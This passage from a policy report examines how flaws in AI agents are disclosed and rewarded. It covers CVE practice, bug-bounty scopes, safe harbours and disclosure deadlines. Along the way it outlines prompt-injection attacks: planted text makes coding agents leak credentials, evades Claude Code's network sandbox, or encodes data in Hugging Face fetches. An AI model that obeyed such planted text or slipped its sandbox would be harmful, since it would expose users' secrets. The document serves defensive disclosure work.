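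Google paid $1,337, according to a post by Guan, one of the five people Google credited. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* lists the amount as undisclosed. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google responded by adding protective instructions to the agent's prompt. The agent kept the same tools, so the defence depends on the model following Google's instructions over a stranger's.

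GitHub first closed the report, calling the flaw "a known issue", but also said it could not reproduce it. Guan replied with parts of Copilot's code, which showed that GitHub had built a filter to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. It still described the exposure as a known limitation of the design, but said it was looking for ways to restrict it further.

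Guan thinks blocking individual commands will not work because other commands can reach the same data, though he did not attempt a full bypass of Anthropic's fix. He recommends allowing each agent only a short list of tools and credentials. An agent that only reviews code, for example, may not need to run commands at all. These limits protect the credentials even if the model is fooled, but they are less useful for Copilot's agent, which has to run code and publish changes.

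Microsoft's security staff examined a related Anthropic product, the Claude Code GitHub Action, and reported that it could expose a job's credentials when the agent processed untrusted content. A Microsoft subsidiary had earlier called this kind of exposure a known limitation.

### A quiet fix in Claude Code

A second dispute between Guan and Anthropic became public in May 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a network sandbox meant to let it contact only approved sites. Guan found that an attacker could disguise a forbidden address as an approved one. Planted text could then make the agent send credentials or private code to any server on the internet.

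Anthropic said it had found the flaw first. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that the company put a fix in its public code on 27 March and shipped it on 31 March in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code. Guan reported the flaw on 3 April, and Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate. The flaw had been present since 20 October 2025, when the sandbox became generally available.

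Guan accepted this timeline but objected that Anthropic had published no CVE, advisory or line in the release notes. He told Lyons (2026), in *Even Claude agrees*, that people with a broken sandbox think they are protected, whereas people without one know they are not. Anthropic answered that anyone could view the fix in its public code. This is true, but few users read every change to a program's components, and people looking for flaws to exploit have more reason to do so.

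An earlier flaw in the same sandbox did receive an identifier, CVE-2025-66479. A setting that should have blocked all outside traffic allowed all of it, until Anthropic released a fix on 26 November 2025. Lyons credits Guan with reporting this flaw, while SecurityWeek credits another researcher. The identifier covered only sandbox-runtime, a library in Claude Code. Guan asked for a second CVE for Claude Code, and Anthropic refused because "the root cause is in the library".

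That is a defensible way to keep a vulnerability list tidy, since one faulty library can appear in many products. But a team using Claude Code may never have heard of the library, and would not connect its CVE with a setting the team had relied on for five weeks.

### A flaw that did get a CVE

In June 2026 a similar flaw in Claude Code received its own CVE. Anthropic had approved all of Hugging Face, a site where anyone can share AI models, so the agent could fetch any page there without asking the user. An attacker who got the agent to read planted text could make it encode private data in its choice of files to fetch. Hugging Face counts downloads, so the attacker could then read the data from the counts.

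The security company Novee reported this flaw through HackerOne. The CVE programme's record, MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), lists it as CVE-2026-54316, with a publication date of 23 June. The affected versions are all those from 0.2.54 until the fix in 2.1.163. Novee presented the work at the Black Hat conference in August, according to a post quoted by the vulnerability tracker Intruder.

Anthropic's software had received CVEs for flaws other than those in "Comment and Control". The Next Web mentions three for the company's Git MCP server, which lets agents work with code repositories.

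The Hugging Face flaw could leak data only if someone first planted text in the agent's prompt. It still fits in a CVE record because the record describes the approved site, not the model's tendency to follow the planted text. Microsoft had also assigned a CVE to EchoLeak, even though the fix was on its own servers. So a flaw can get a CVE even if it involves prompt injection or affects a hosted product.

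### Why CVEs fit agent flaws badly

A CVE record works best for software that people install. It lists the product, the affected versions and the safe version. A scanner can then check a company's computers against it and warn the administrator to update.

Much of what a CVE offers is useless for a hosted product. When OpenAI changes ChatGPT's website, every user gets the change at once, so administrators have no old version to find and no update to install. The company may also change the model, the filters and the standing instructions several times without giving customers version numbers. Customers can still learn from a CVE that their data was at risk during a certain period, but vulnerability scanners have no installed version to check.

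A model can also respond differently to the same planted text from one run to the next, so the maker may be unable to reproduce a genuine flaw. Confirming a repair is just as hard. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time and the maker tries it 20 times after changing the product. Even if the change did nothing, all 20 attempts would fail about 36% of the time (0.95^20). If the attack worked half the time, five failures in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

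If the fault lies in the model, it is also unclear which product should carry the CVE identifier. One model may run inside thousands of applications, some of which give it no access to anything worth stealing. A new model may make an attack less likely without stopping it, so no version can be listed as the fix. The Next Web describes prompt injection flaws as a grey zone for this reason, closer to emergent model behaviour than to a bug in code.

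Severity scores have similar problems. Intruder lists the Hugging Face flaw as 6.0 (medium) under the newer version of the standard scoring system and 9.1 (critical) under the older one. The scores differ partly because the assessors made different assumptions. For the higher score, they assumed that an attacker could alter data as well as read it, without any involvement from the user. For the lower score, they counted only the reading and factored in that the attack requires certain conditions. A company that fixes critical flaws immediately and leaves medium ones for later could do either here, depending on which score it used.

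These difficulties are a good reason not to give every successful prompt injection a CVE. If researchers could claim one for each new wording that worked against a model, the list would fill up with variations of a single weakness that nobody can fix.

### Users on old versions

They are a weaker excuse for silence about "Comment and Control". Customers set up the jobs that run Anthropic's and Google's agents, and they can pin a version, which means telling GitHub to keep using one particular release. Pinning is a sensible precaution because it stops a faulty or malicious update from entering a project unnoticed, but it also blocks the fix. Guan told Lyons he knew for certain that some users had pinned a vulnerable version.

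The Hugging Face flaw shows how an identifier can help. According to the advisory text in PT Security's *PT-2026-50594*, people whose copy of Claude Code updated automatically already had the fix, while those who updated by hand needed to install it. Some users got Claude Code through the business software supplier Red Hat, which includes it in its developer product OpenShift Dev Spaces. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* gives the included version as 2.1.138, which is vulnerable, and lists the fix as deferred.

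Red Hat's customers therefore remained exposed for a time, but the CVE let them find that out. Without it, Red Hat would have had to notice the change in Anthropic's release and recognize its importance on its own.

The companies' case is strongest where a warning would not help anyone act. Customers of GitHub's hosted Copilot agent could not have installed a fix, but if they had known about the flaw, they could have checked old issues for hidden instructions and replaced any credentials that might have leaked. Anthropic warned users in its documentation, which reaches new users as they set up the tool, but people who had set it up a year earlier had little reason to read it again.

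A company can publish an advisory without issuing a CVE. Guan told Lyons that a company may reasonably issue CVEs or not, "but the advisory is a must". An advisory could describe the flaw in ordinary language, give the dates when customers were exposed and tell them which credentials to replace, without settling whether the model or the software was at fault. This seems a modest demand, and the companies have not answered it in their published replies. Anthropic has at least created a senior post for such matters; SecurityWeek lists Lindsey Cerkovnik as its new head of vulnerability disclosure and security community.

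### What four bounty programmes accept

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have programmes that take reports about AI, but many smaller companies do not. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no established policy and only 18% mentioned AI risks. They classed 46 companies as actively clarifying their position on AI flaws, 115 as silent and 103 as restrictive.

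Companies that stated a scope most consistently accepted reports about data access, authorisation and model theft, and most often excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements that models make up). Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 AI incidents and 260 academic articles, and concluded that companies may be slower to address these flaws than researchers are to describe them.

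OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March. It accepts reports of problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities, including attacks in which an attacker's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. Such an attack must work at least 50% of the time. The programme also covers agents that misuse OpenAI's own website on a large scale, leaks of the company's secrets and ways around account bans. OpenAI had no such programme in 2024, when it closed Rehberger's report on false memories as a "Model Safety Issue".

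The programme excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular risks, such as biological ones. OpenAI gave no payment figures in the announcement, but Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a digest of SecurityWeek's report, puts the maximum at $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with clear suggestions for a fix.

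Google started a separate AI programme in October 2025, after two of its staff admitted that the scope of its AI rewards "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Google sorts reports mainly by what the attacker achieves. Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists outcomes such as changing a victim's account, leaking data without approval and persistently manipulating someone's AI environment. If a model only produces objectionable text, users are supposed to report it through the product.

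SecurityWeek lists maximum rewards of $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in Google's flagship products and $15,000 for the same attacks in its standard products. Stealing sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in flagship and standard products and up to $10,000 in others. VPNHub's *Google launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program* explains that some headlines give a figure of $30,000 because Google can add bonuses for novelty and report quality. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* set a range of $100 to $13,337 under its older abuse programme.

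Microsoft pays $250 to $30,000 for flaws in Copilot, according to Techzine's *Microsoft increases bug bounty rewards for Copilot security vulnerabilities*. In February 2025 the company began paying up to $5,000 for moderate flaws, which had earned nothing before. It grades reports on two severity scales, one for AI and one for online services, according to its *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (2025).

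Microsoft's Copilot rules exclude prompt injection that affects only the attacker, leaks of a product's hidden instructions and cases where a model appears to run code but does not. Content problems have a separate reporting route. Microsoft says a report that falls outside the Microsoft 365 Copilot programme may still earn an award under a general policy.

Anthropic takes reports through HackerOne, and its payment to Guan shows that it accepts reports of at least some prompt injection attacks on its agents. The table compares the other three companies' rules.

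| Company | Prompt injection | Jailbreaks and objectionable text | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety programme | Accepted if it harms a user and works at least 50% of the time | Jailbreaks excluded, except in private campaigns | Up to $7,500 |
| Google | Judged by the harm to the victim and the product's tier | Objectionable text reported through the product | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
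| Microsoft, Copilot | Accepted if it affects someone besides the attacker | Content problems reported separately | $250 to $30,000 |

### What the rules encourage people to look for

All these rules favour attacks that harm another person. In 2022 and 2023, outsiders put much of their effort into getting chatbots to reveal hidden instructions. Microsoft would pay nothing for such a finding today, but would pay for an email that makes Copilot leak someone else's files. This is a sensible use of the money, but it leaves jailbreaks mostly to hobbyists, invited testers and contests.

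OpenAI's 50% rule helps staff reproduce an attack quickly and tell whether a fix has worked. Attacks can meet the threshold, as the arena's successful attacks on Claude and GPT models did when Dziemian and colleagues reran them. But the rule excludes some attacks that would be profitable for a criminal. An email that hijacks one agent in five would not qualify, though someone who sent it to 1,000 people whose agents read it could expect about 200 successes. A researcher who finds such an attack has to spend more time making it more reliable, and therefore more dangerous, before OpenAI will pay for it.

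Microsoft's bounty rules exclude types of flaw for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations", and Google's older rules excluded anything Google already knew about. Companies can't pay everyone who reports the same bug. But a company is more likely to know about a widespread weakness, so an outsider may earn nothing for showing that it still works. GitHub made much the same argument about Copilot before it agreed to pay.

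Outsiders also have to trust the company when it says it already knew about a flaw. In the sandbox dispute, Anthropic could point to a public change made a week before Guan's report, but a case Willison described in July 2026 is harder to check. A malicious web page got Claude to give away a user's name, home city and employer through the links it chose to open. Anthropic paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally, and then fixed the flaw by stopping Claude from following links inside pages it had fetched. That may well be true, but if Anthropic had known for long, it had left users exposed until an outsider demonstrated the flaw.

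Microsoft also restricts reports by where the fault lies. Researchers must report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, even if they found them in Copilot. They therefore have to decide whether the model or the product is at fault, often without being able to see inside either. OpenAI transfers reports between its own safety and security programmes, so sending one to the wrong programme does less harm.

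Companies can also use bounty amounts to direct attention. Microsoft offered bonus multipliers for certain categories of serious flaw, including prompt injection, for a live hacking event that has since closed. Google's bounties encourage people to test its flagship products and look for attacks that change accounts. These priorities probably match where most users would be harmed, but they give people less reason to examine a minor tool that holds valuable credentials.

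Nobody has measured how strongly payments affect what outsiders look for, and money is only part of their motivation. Guan and the others received $1,937 in total for the three "Comment and Control" findings, including $100 for the first, paid after a month. The published account also brought Guan coverage in the technology press, which can be worth more than the bounties to someone building a reputation in security. Finders therefore have a strong reason to publish their own accounts when a company pays little and discloses nothing.

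## Ways to channel outside discovery responsibly

Leading AI companies' terms of service forbid much of the testing that outsiders do, so a company that dislikes a report of a flaw could close the finder's account or sue.

### Permission to test

Longpre, Kapoor and others (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Colleagues told them that people had responded by choosing milder subjects or sharing findings only with close contacts. These reports came from informal discussions, and nobody knows how much research the fear of suspension prevented.

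Longpre and colleagues asked companies to offer two safe harbours to researchers who test in good faith under stated rules. A legal one would protect them from lawsuits, and a technical one would protect their accounts from bans. The technical one is harder to provide because a researcher's attack can look like a criminal's. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or non-profits could vouch for researchers, or that companies could offer a clear appeal after a suspension. Vouching would suit academics better than hobbyists, who may not know anyone at a university. Anyone could appeal, but only after losing access to their account.

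More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. The US Department of Justice had already made a similar promise for ordinary security research in 2022, when it said it would not use the main US anti-hacking law to charge people for good-faith work. But that policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Making an agent leak files is clearly security research, but it's less clear that getting a model to write something dangerous counts.

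HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research on 20 January. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, even if they bypass technical protections, and exempts them from terms of service that would restrict their research. If someone else sues, the company will help make it known that the research was in good faith. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* says conduct such as withholding a finding until the company pays or taking sensitive data unnecessarily may not qualify.

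HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for ordinary security research by default in new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version, which covers only systems they own or control. This is a serious gap for agents, because one test may involve a mailbox, a code repository and an MCP server from different companies. OpenAI tells people who test MCP under its safety bounty to follow the terms of any third parties. Researchers can reduce the risk by using their own accounts and servers, but they can't always avoid other companies' systems.

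Under the 7 May 2026 version of its bounty programme rules, Anthropic will not take legal action against people who make a good-faith effort to follow them, but it decides who qualifies in its "sole determination". HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* advises against this and says the company and the researcher should try to agree on what counts as good faith. Anthropic's safe harbour also mentions only legal action, so it doesn't include the protection for accounts that Longpre and colleagues wanted.

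OpenAI's public programme and Anthropic's programme both exclude jailbreaks, though Anthropic takes reports of them at a separate email address. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI chooses its invited testers through applications and that some of them work as little as five to ten hours a year. The terms therefore favour people who hijack a test agent over people who want to study jailbreaks without an invitation.

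### One flaw, several companies

An attack that works on one company's agent often works on others, and Guan had to report "Comment and Control" to three companies separately. If a finder tells only one affected company, the other companies' users stay exposed. Those users may be worse off once the first company publishes its fix, because attackers can then try the same idea on the other agents.

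A 2025 paper by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposes standard flaw reports and a coordinated way to distribute them to everyone affected. HackerOne cites it among the recommendations behind its AI safe harbour. For an agent, a useful standard report would name the model as well as the product, describe the path the data took, and give the number of attempts and successes. Another company could then quickly check whether data could take the same path through its own agent.

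Companies' rules can help or hinder researchers who want to warn others about a flaw. Anthropic says it will never try to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies, but it asks them not to tell any third party about a flaw in its own systems without its written permission. A start-up whose agent runs on Claude might need to know about that flaw, but it would have to wait for Anthropic to tell it.

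Confidential programmes can create the same problem. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to look for security flaws. Anthropic originally required them to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reported that in May 2026 Anthropic let them share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public if they followed responsible disclosure standards.

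Sharing an attack more widely raises the risk that someone leaks it before everyone has fixed the flaw. The organisers of Gray Swan's arena limited this risk by giving each company only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. Another option is to send everyone a description of the channel and give the working attack only to companies that need it to test a fix.

### The DEF CON trial of 2024

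A trial at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024 showed how much work it can take to handle reports about even one developer's model. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Allen Institute for AI invited hackers to find flaws in its open language model, OLMo. The trial defined a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope. This definition is broader than that of a security vulnerability, since a model can have a flaw even if nobody attacks it.

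The organisers first wrote documentation that stated the model's purpose and made deliberately ambitious claims, so that participants had something to test the model against. Over two days, 495 participants tried to prove the claims wrong and submitted 200 reports. A panel judged whether each flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the documentation, and paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available. The software logged every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't hide the attempts in which the model had behaved well.

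Most reports failed the first check. Typically, the participant had produced one bad answer of a known kind, but the panel wanted evidence that the model failed systematically. On the first day, the panel introduced a $50 reward for interesting single examples and kept the $500 reward for systematic flaws. Participants then submitted so many jailbreaks that the panel stopped paying $50 for them that evening.

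These changes frustrated one security engineer, who had relied heavily on jailbreaks. After several conversations with the panel, the engineer learned to demonstrate systematic failures and eventually earned $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe the engineer would have given up without the early $50 rewards. Those small rewards had also encouraged the mass-produced jailbreaks, so a programme that wants to attract beginners needs to limit what it pays them for.

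The panel also discovered a mistake in its own set-up. OLMo came with a filter, WildGuard, which was supposed to block harmful requests. The organisers had connected it so that it only sent these requests back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, which made jailbreaks easier. Participants couldn't see this, and many reports that seemed to be about the model partly reflected this mistake. A standard report therefore needs to cover the whole system, but an outsider may not know what the system contains.

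The trial involved one developer and a chatbot, so it didn't test how to distribute reports among companies or how to judge an agent's actions. An agent's actions may be easier to judge in one respect, because a program can check whether a private file has left a test computer. The panel struggled to decide which texts were harmful, since the answer could depend on the user's purpose or culture. It also relied on talking to participants in person, which would be much harder for a programme that receives thousands of reports online.

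### Invalid reports and suspended bounties

By 2026, AI tools could write a convincing security report in minutes, and many of these reports were wrong. curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, ended its bug bounty at the end of January. In its published rules, the project threatened to "ban you and ridicule you in public" for wasting its time. Yet its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

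When curl ended its bounty, it also moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub. Stenberg soon called the move a mistake, and in February curl went back to receiving reports through HackerOne, as he explained in *curl security moves again* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026). Maintainers can therefore stop paying for reports and still want a bounty platform's tools for handling them.

Google had a similar problem with the bounty programme for its open-source software, which includes the Go programming language. In March 2026 it described a "massive surge in AI-generated reports". Some gave invented explanations of how to trigger a flaw. Keverenge (2026) explains in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that others identified real coding mistakes in places where they did little harm. CSO Online (2026) wrote that Google would no longer accept AI-generated reports, but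 in the statement it quoted, Google said only that it would require stronger proof for some classes of report, such as a reproduction in its automatic testing service or a fix that the project had already accepted.

This wasn't enough, and on 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bug bounty programme, saying that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid. It plans to give an update in early 2027. Reports submitted before October are unaffected (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*), and the programme still accepts reports about attacks on the software supply chain. Flaws closely linked to Google's AI products go to its AI bounty programme instead (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). The pause therefore probably has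 little effect on people who test Google's agents.

### Valid reports that nobody has fixed

AI tools also find more real flaws than people can repair, and rejecting bad reports faster would not solve that problem. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), Anthropic had identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects by late November 2026 but had confirmed fixes for only 629, or 12%. Some of the rest may be recent findings, or flaws that maintainers fixed without telling Anthropic, so the true share of repaired flaws could be higher. Still, a few slow projects could not account for a gap this large.

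Well-funded organisations also have trouble keeping up, as the growing backlog on HackerOne's platform shows. The company's chief executive, Kara Sprague, thinks that confirming a flaw, judging what it threatens and deciding who should deal with it now cause more delay than the repair itself.

Filters can keep reports of invented bugs away from maintainers, but a maintainer with 50 confirmed flaws needs time, money or patches from other people. Some filters could even add to the backlog of unfixed flaws by letting valid reports through faster.

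### Proof, reputation and deposits

Requiring reporters to reproduce a flaw makes them do more of the checking. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 300 runs in which an AI agent looked for flaws in open-source code. Checking a suspected flaw cost about 11 times as much as suggesting one, so a reporter who skips the check leaves most of the work to the maintainer. Anthropic's bounty rules require a working demonstration and allow the company to close unverified AI-written reports.

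Software can do part of the checking. *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that replays a reported attack on a clean copy of an Android app. Small programs then check whether the attack broke one of the app's security rules, for example by letting another app fake the phone's location. These checks can catch new flaws because they don't depend on how the attacker broke the rule.

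The system takes a lot of work to set up, since the researchers wrote 495 checks for just 13 apps. The general checks never caught anything, so each app needed its own. A clean result doesn't prove that a report is wrong. But the maker of an agent could use the same idea by planting a fake secret in a test mailbox and checking whether it leaks. This would confirm many data leaks, though not a misleading summary or a false memory. The maker would also need to replay the attack several times, since an agent's responses vary.

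A second filter is the reporter's track record. In 2026 HackerOne began prioritizing people whose earlier reports had been valid, reproducible and new. Sprague (2026), in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, admits that other people's reports now wait longer, and says a newcomer with good findings must be able to rise quickly. McGregor and colleagues also recommended a reputation system after the DEF CON trial. Such a system would save reviewers time, but a hobbyist who has found one serious flaw has no record. Reputation should probably affect only the order in which people read reports, with an automatic check to move a newcomer's confirmed finding to the front.

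Programmes could also ask for a deposit and return it if the report turns out to be valid. Sophos' programme gives a rough idea of the effect. It paid for 19% of reports, at an average of $450 per paid report, or about $85 per report received. With a $20 deposit, the average reporter would lose about $16 per report and still come out ahead. Someone who sent hundreds of automated guesses and was right 1% of the time would earn $4.50 per report and lose almost $20 in deposits.

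Requiring a deposit with each report has serious drawbacks. A sum that barely matters to a professional may stop a student or someone in a poorer country. The company would also decide whether to keep the money, which gives it a reason to reject reports. Projects that pay no bounty, such as curl, would ask volunteers to risk money with no chance of a reward. A deposit might work for people who send many reports in a short time, if the first few were free.

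### Paying people to assess and repair

Programmes can also hire people to assess reports, without putting a price on reporting. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation secured $12.5 million from Google, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and OpenAI to help open-source maintainers cope with AI-written reports, according to daily.dev's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*. The money pays for AI tools that sort and process the reports. If the foundation divided it equally among the 680 projects in which Anthropic found flaws, each would get about $18,000, enough to pay an engineer for only a short time.

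Companies whose models find flaws can also help fix them. Anthropic promises to include a patch with its reports where possible, and to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings. It also offers eligible maintainers six months of free access to its models. Google encourages people who can't submit to its paused programme to apply for rewards for security improvements instead. Rewarding fixes makes particular sense for open-source agents such as OpenClaw, because outsiders can write the fixes themselves.

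Sprague argues that companies should also keep paying human hunters, because AI models share blind spots and people bring different ideas. HackerOne sells access to those hunters, so it has a financial interest in this argument. Sprague points to payments of more than $47 million in the first half of 2026, up more than 25% from a year earlier. But many of those hunters use AI, so the payments don't show how much the people contributed.

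The Android tests give some independent support for the worry about blind spots. Three vulnerabilities accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs, and all five AI agents found the same four flaws. However, when the agents worked without the source code, three of them each found a flaw that the others missed, so using several models helps too. Google has changed its Android bounties to favour flaws that are harder for AI tools to find, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. This is probably a better use of human hunters than paying them to compete with cheap automated searches.

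### When to publish

For years, many people who found software flaws gave makers about 90 days to fix a flaw before making it public. In November 2026, two prominent finders announced much shorter deadlines. Both expect that if one AI model can find a flaw, someone else's model will soon find it too, so keeping it private protects users for less time.

*Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) sets out the new rules of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. The team now publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the maker has fixed it. The deadline falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Makers had warned that a sudden change would expose users to unfixed flaws, and that some companies might stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. They also feared having to fix flaws found by Project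 Zero before more serious ones found by others.

Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced deadlines of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, which apply to reports sent from 1 January 2027. Anthropic may allow another 14 days if the maker is making progress. Both organisations keep a seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already using.

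The dates of earlier reports give an idea of how hard a 30-day deadline would be for the makers of AI agents.

| Product | Days from report to fix | Fixed within 90 days | Fixed within 60 days | Fixed within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLWeb, file access | 34 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Azure AI Playground, image leak | At most 51 | Yes | Yes | Not known |
| Bing Chat, image leak | At most 68 | Yes | Not known | Not known |
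| GitHub Copilot Chat, image leak | At most 112 | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Comet, local files | At most 114 | Not known | Not known | No |
| ChatGPT, image leak | About 250, and incomplete | No | No | No |

None of the six clearly met a 30-day deadline, but these makers didn't face one, and some would surely have worked faster if they had. Zapier and Perplexity each made a first change within days of learning about other flaws. OpenAI took so long because it had first decided not to make a fix, and a deadline might have changed that decision.

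Anthropic's deadlines apply to flaws it finds in other organisations' software. Outsiders who find flaws in Anthropic's own products must wait for written confirmation before they publish. Its bounty rules set no deadline for giving that confirmation, though they refer researchers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and says it supports the right to publish. It would be fairer if it also accepted the 30 days it gives everyone else.

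### How much to publish, and what to do about silence

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about how long to hold back details after a fix. Project Zero used to give users an extra 30 days to install an update. Silvanovich now considers this pointless, because attackers can use AI to work out the flaw from the update almost immediately. Anthropic still plans to wait 30 days after a fix before publishing full technical details, so that more people can update first.

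How much detail to publish about a flaw in an agent depends on the product. OpenClaw's fixes are public, so keeping quiet about them mostly leaves ordinary users uninformed. With a hosted product, attackers usually can't examine the fix, and the same attack text may still work on other companies' agents. The finder can publish the channel, the path the data took, the consequence and the dates, but withhold the exact attack text until those companies have had time to respond. This gives customers enough to protect themselves, although other researchers can't fully check the claim until the finder publishes the rest.

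If a maker doesn't respond, the finder can ask an independent coordinator to contact it. Anthropic plans to do this after 15 days, down from 30, and to publish once the deadline passes, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. A coordinator would have helped Rehberger, who wrote to makers of ChatGPT plugins whose contact pages no longer existed. Project Zero lists the maker, the product and the report date soon after it reports a flaw, so the public can know about the report without learning how the attack works.

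The law sets some deadlines too. From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of products with digital elements to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The duty falls on the maker, not an outside finder, and a harmless test in the finder's own account would not normally trigger it. The duty applies more clearly to software that people install, such as a coding agent, than to a service that runs entirely on a company's website.

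### One report from start to finish

Suppose a student discovers that a mail agent sends out private text after it reads a certain kind of invitation. The student first checks the maker's bounty page and sees that the company has adopted the safe harbour for AI research. The safe harbour protects the student from the agent's maker but not from the mail provider, so the student uses two personal test accounts and a made-up secret. The attack works in 13 of 20 attempts.

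On day 1 the student fills in a standard report with the agent's version, the model it uses, the channel and the 20 results. The student has no track record, so the report would normally wait behind those of better-known hunters. But the maker's software replays the attack in a test mailbox, detects the fake secret leaving and sends the report straight to an engineer. If the programme charges a deposit, the student then gets it back.

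The engineer finds that the agent can send mail to any address without asking the user. The maker can fix this itself, but the model's tendency to follow instructions in the invitation may affect other products. On day 3 the maker tells the model's developer, and a coordinator sends a description of the channel to two other makers of similar agents. One, a volunteer project, also receives a suggested patch. The other doesn't reply, so the coordinator tries another contact on day 15.

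On day 20 the maker releases a version that asks the user before sending mail to a new address. The volunteers finish their own fix a week later. If criminals had started using the attack in the meantime, everyone would have switched to the seven-day deadline, and the maker might have had to notify the EU authorities within 24 hours.

On day 30 the maker and the student publish a notice that names the affected versions, gives the dates when users were exposed and explains how to check the sent folder for messages the user didn't write. A CVE lets administrators find old copies of the agent. They also state in the notice that the company that never replied has not confirmed a fix, so that its customers can disconnect their mailboxes. The student keeps the wording of the invitation private for another 30 days.
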